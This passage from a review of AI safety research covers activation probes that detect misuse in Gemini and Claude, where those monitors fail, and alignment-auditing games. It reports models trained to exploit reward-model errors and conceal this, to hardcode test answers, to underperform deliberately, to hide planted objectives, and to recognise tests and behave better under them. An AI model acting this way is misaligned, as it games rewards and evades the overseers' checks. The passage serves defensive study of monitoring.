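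The probe was still sensitive to single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model.

### Why long inputs defeat ordinary probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes monitor users' inputs but not the model's replies. Detecting these requests is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

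Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a tiny part of one. Suppose that a request consists of 10 tokens that each score 4, that ordinary tokens score −1, and that the alarm threshold is 0:

| Input | Mean | Maximum | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The request within 1,000 tokens | −0.95 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 6 | −0.99 | 6 | −0.3 |

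The mean misses the request in the longer input. The maximum detects it but also produces a false positive because of one stray token. The rolling average classifies all three inputs correctly.

An attention probe can work on a 1,000-token input but fail on a much longer one. Suppose it gives each token in the request 148 times the weight of an ordinary token (a difference of 5 in the exponent). The request then has 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input, which gives a score of 2, but only 0.16% in a 900,000-token input, which gives a score of −0.99. Training only on short inputs doesn't require a larger difference in weight.

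Kramár and colleagues tried two main remedies. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. Each head keeps only its highest token score, and the probe adds up the results. Their other design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one. The table compares these designs with older ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier:

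| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
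| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The MultiMax probe finds nearly every attack in long inputs but raises too many false alarms, as expected from a maximum over so many tokens. The rolling-window probe is a good compromise, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

The weighted error combines results from nine test sets, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, but it can hide a serious failure. The attention probe's weighted error was only 3.53%, even though it missed almost nine in ten attacks in long inputs.

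Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and came up with taking maxima without being given the idea. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, and its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-window probe. The search used some long inputs to score candidates, but the probe was trained without them.

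### Training data and the deployment in Gemini

Training on long inputs also fixes the attention probe, but it made training use 22 times the resources, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory and the system has to keep moving them in and out. A better pooling rule avoids most of this increase.

Whatever their pooling method, all the probes in the table missed more than a quarter of attacks that develop over several turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They do not report how the miss rate changes with more multi-turn examples, so it's unclear how far extra data would close the gap with Flash.

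The new designs also offer little benefit when deployment inputs resemble the training data. On public datasets where they do, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as AlphaEvolve's design. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' finding that simple averaging works well for high-stakes conversations, where the relevant information may be spread throughout the text.

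Flash had a lower weighted error than any of the probes, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined Flash with the rolling-window probe, using two thresholds. An input passes if its probe score is below the lower threshold and is flagged if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies the inputs in between. The best version sent 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone.

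The researchers also report a cascade that is more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, as in the 2% example above. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, though, and may differ on live traffic.

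### The probe in front of Claude's classifier

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both were language models trained on synthetic data based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The paper's new system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, starts with a linear probe.

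The probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers and scores the exchange while Claude is writing, so it can raise an alarm before the reply is finished. The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards assigning a 0.5 probability of harm to the shared beginning.

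Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray token has less effect. They then weight the training loss towards the tokens with the highest averages:

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ ℓₜ

Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, and ℓₜ is the usual loss for predicting the exchange's label at that token. If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so scoring the beginning as harmless adds very little to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm. This suits a live monitor, where a single alarm can block the rest of the reply.

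When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the sliding window:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × old average

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. The system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Claude's safeguards. At the same refusal rate, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did only slightly better. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The best probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

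The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the final system therefore runs the Haiku classifier on the exchange and averages the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Anthropic measured this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025. (A shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without acting on the scores.) Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe sent about 550 to the classifier, and the system marked five for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the requests that the probe flagged.

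| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the original system's 0.38%, but Anthropic's newer version of that design refused only 0.073%, and two systems without a probe refused even less. The probe therefore helps mainly by making the system less expensive to run.

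The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single classifier that reads both prompt and reply. Part of this saving comes from a newer, better-optimised classifier, which uses three times less computation even without the probe. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to that classifier reduces computation by a further factor of up to 18.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious weakness, which gave it the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per attempt among the four designs. Determined people can evade detectors like these, so developers combine them with other safeguards.

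### Training with few positive examples

A company has plenty of harmless traffic but may have only a few examples of a new kind of misuse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the harmless examples can make up for this shortage. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, using a few positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

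With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple calculation for a difference-of-means probe suggests why the gain disappears. If individual activations vary around their group's average with variance σ², the variance of the difference between the two estimated averages is

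σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it falls to about 0.2σ², so half the noise disappears. With 100 of each, the variance is already down to 0.02σ², and more negatives have little left to improve.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more positive examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Producing ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the language model's style.

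The word "reliable" in the title overstates the evidence. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 in the one-to-ten range but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031. Spam is also an easy concept for current models, and neither task involves misuse. The study supports using all available harmless traffic in training, but it doesn't show that a few examples would be enough for a monitor like Google's or Anthropic's.

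### Detection without a mechanism

None of these studies identifies which parts of the model compute the signal that the probes read. Researchers improved the probes by changing the pooling, the training loss and the data, and judged each change by the probe's error rate. AlphaEvolve could search for better designs because the search required only such a score and no explanation of how the model computes the signal.

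Anthropic found that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. This suggests that activations provide evidence the classifier doesn't use, but the team did not identify that evidence. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. Google and Anthropic built useful detectors without answering either question, and neither team used its probe to look for a mechanism.

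## Alignment audits: white-box tools in the search for hidden behaviours

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviours in a model. Google and Anthropic could train their misuse probes because they knew what to detect, but an auditor doesn't know in advance what the behaviours are. A model might secretly favour one country or flatter one group of users, and nobody can train a probe for every possibility. Audits are therefore a test of the earlier claim that sparse autoencoders are most valuable for finding unknown problems. Researchers compare tools in auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is.

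### A model that exploits its reward model

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included fake documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the automatic stand-ins for human raters in RLHF. They include a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor who notices a symptom such as the chocolate must still discover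 that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play the game in place of people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's data left out the fake documents. The features may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. In a real audit, the text that caused a behaviour may be very rare, or no particular text may have caused it. An autoencoder could then miss the concept, as the one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet missed many London boroughs.

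### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Human teams cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B and had an AI investigator audit them. The models have 14 behaviours between them, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrate it, and in others with 40,000 made-up documents that describe it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The first fine-tunes a model on its confessions, rewritten by another model to reveal nothing. The second, KTO, also penalises the original confessions.

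The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling forces it to begin its reply with words the investigator chooses. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text without a chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The table also includes Petri, an automated auditor that runs test conversations, and honesty steering, which adds an honesty direction to the activations:

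| Tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Besides honesty steering, the researchers tested four white-box tools: a second kind of steering, autoencoder features, activation oracles (explained below) and the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activation into the words it would predict. The average effect of all five white-box tools depended on how the model was trained:

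| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten confessions | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Rewritten confessions | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, whichever kind of training against confession they had received. On models trained with conversations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Text completion may work on document-trained models because it makes them reproduce something like their training documents. If so, it has the same limitation as the autoencoder in the earlier game.

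These results don't show that activations contain less evidence than text. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the scaffolded tools write new prompts and accept hints from the investigator. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may leave no trace in the activations from a generic prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

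### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced accurate evidence that didn't help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour is to write programs that look complete but hardcode the answers to test cases. The autoencoder revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

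Autoencoder features were more useful for finding a model's bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Given autoencoder features for AI governance and criticism of government, it questioned the model about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing the tools, so the autoencoder's result may be inflated.

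Some tools made the investigator worse by distracting it. Models with honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. This may be partly due to the base model, since Cooney found that Llama-3.3-70B confesses to hidden traits even without special training. Petri's summaries also changed which behaviours the investigator found. With them, it caught excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it caught a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

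Investigators also failed to use tools that could have helped. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never called it. The scaffolded version avoids this by generating the prompts itself. A more capable investigator might not need that help, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

### Asking a language model about activations

An activation oracle answers ordinary-language questions about another model's activations, so an auditor could ask "What is the secret word?" without training a new probe or interpreting thousands of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study.

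The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. In an early layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), then h has length 5, the rescaled v is (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

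The oracle was trained on roughly one million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the place where the activation came from. The researchers then tested it on models that had acquired secrets in fine-tuning or received them in encoded instructions. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow hidden instructions, the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method, but prompting those models in the right way worked better.

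The oracle matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. It was not trained on activations from the fine-tuned models, so it had learned more than a fixed list of labels. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and doesn't express uncertainty.

Another problem is that the oracle can add its own inferences. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Activation Oracles*, gives the example of a model whose activations represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might combine the clues and wrongly report that the model had reached that conclusion. A linear probe is less able to do this. The summary also calls oracles fundamentally non-mechanistic, because their answers do not show which computations produced an activation.

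### Why the answers are hard to trust

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports tests of the published oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models, which have no planted secrets. In one test, nearly half of the answers were vague or generic, for example saying that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described the model as considering the letters in "BANANA".

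Correct answers can also mislead, because the oracle may be recovering words that anyone could read in the transcript. About 600,000 of its training examples teach it to reconstruct nearby text. The researchers call this text inversion and designed a test to rule it out. They gave the model puzzles with a missing fact and made it write, at one point, the same words it had written for the complete puzzle. The nearby text was then identical in both versions, although one puzzle lacked a fact. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information for 59% of the complete puzzles.

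In another test, the oracle had to identify answers that the model had changed to suit a user's stated preference. Its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so its advantage may come from memorisation.

The oracle detected a steering vector for pirate speech even when it was too weak for another language model to detect any change in the text. Fine-tuning may similarly add a constant direction to a model organism's activations, which would help explain why oracles do better on model organisms than on ordinary models.

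An outside auditor may also have to build the oracle from the suspect model itself, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used the version from before the secret was added. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built this way rarely recovers the hidden word. Better training data may help with some of the other problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination after training on text from the target model and on questions that can't be answered from nearby text.

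### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the labelled questions with a reconstruction test. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short written explanation z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimises the error

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

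where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. This is the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of active features. The explanations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. The two models could, in principle, develop a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French. This hardly affected the reconstruction, which is good evidence against a code. But the explanations often contain invented details, such as quotations that don't occur in the text. Claims about general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens.

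The researchers then returned to the model with the invented Oxford paper. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic data without the fake documents, and gave them to an auditing agent. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

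The new tool still failed in at least 85% of these audits. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but it helped them connect those behaviours to a common cause. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they often found the fake documents almost immediately, and the tool added nothing. Unlike the oracle in the hidden-word study, the tool recovered a secret when it was built from the suspect model itself, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

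Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the explanations to investigate faults nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, which suggested the model had inferred from weak cues that the user was foreign. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

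In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph, the method Lindsey and colleagues used for hallucination, supported this by showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the calculator's. A non-mechanistic reading of activations therefore led researchers to a partial mechanism, as we would expect if monitoring is a precursor to mechanistic interpretability.

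### Awareness of being tested

An audit can also go wrong because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Most of the white-box evidence on this comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on white-box investigations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found autoencoder features related to evaluations activated more often over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that such features were active on emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned testing much less and sometimes misbehaved more.

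Anthropic inferred from these measurements that recognising a test influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. The intervention is evidence that the features affect behaviour, but what they represent is less certain. One of them concerned AI safety, so suppressing it could have made the model less careful as well as less suspicious. With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

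Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features for Claude Opus 4.6. The model said it was being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card's warning that other analyses, some of them internal, suggest the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured this with natural language autoencoders. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if the explanation of any one of them referred to an evaluation. The results for Opus 4.6 included:

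| Source of the transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Tests for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, a coding agent | 4% |
| Ordinary chats on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the tests for destructive actions, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic infers that Claude suspects a test more often than it says. The percentages are hard to interpret as rates of belief, though, because a reference on one token in 50 is enough to count. If tokens were independent, a 0.6% chance of a reference on each would produce the 26% figure. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

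In two further checks, making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised it. Neither check fully separates belief from format. Realistic prompts also look less like benchmark questions, and earlier work found that probes for test awareness mostly responded to that format. The added direction was in the activations the tool read, so the tool could have detected it whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

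The method also misses awareness that the model states openly. In one blackmail test, it found less awareness than the transcripts contained. Notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, report a similar result. The model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of turns, and the white-box reading clearly matched in only 0.3%. The white-box reading also found unstated awareness in another 6.5%. Text and activations therefore seem to identify largely different cases, so an audit that used only one of them would miss many.

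In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless or destructive. This is an inference about what the model knows while it acts. Templeton and colleagues had cautioned that a model can represent a lie without telling one, and a representation of wrongdoing could likewise come from a description of the action in the transcript. To support the claim that the model knows this about its own actions, researchers would have to show that the representation is weaker when the model only reads about the same action, and that changing the representation affects what the model does.
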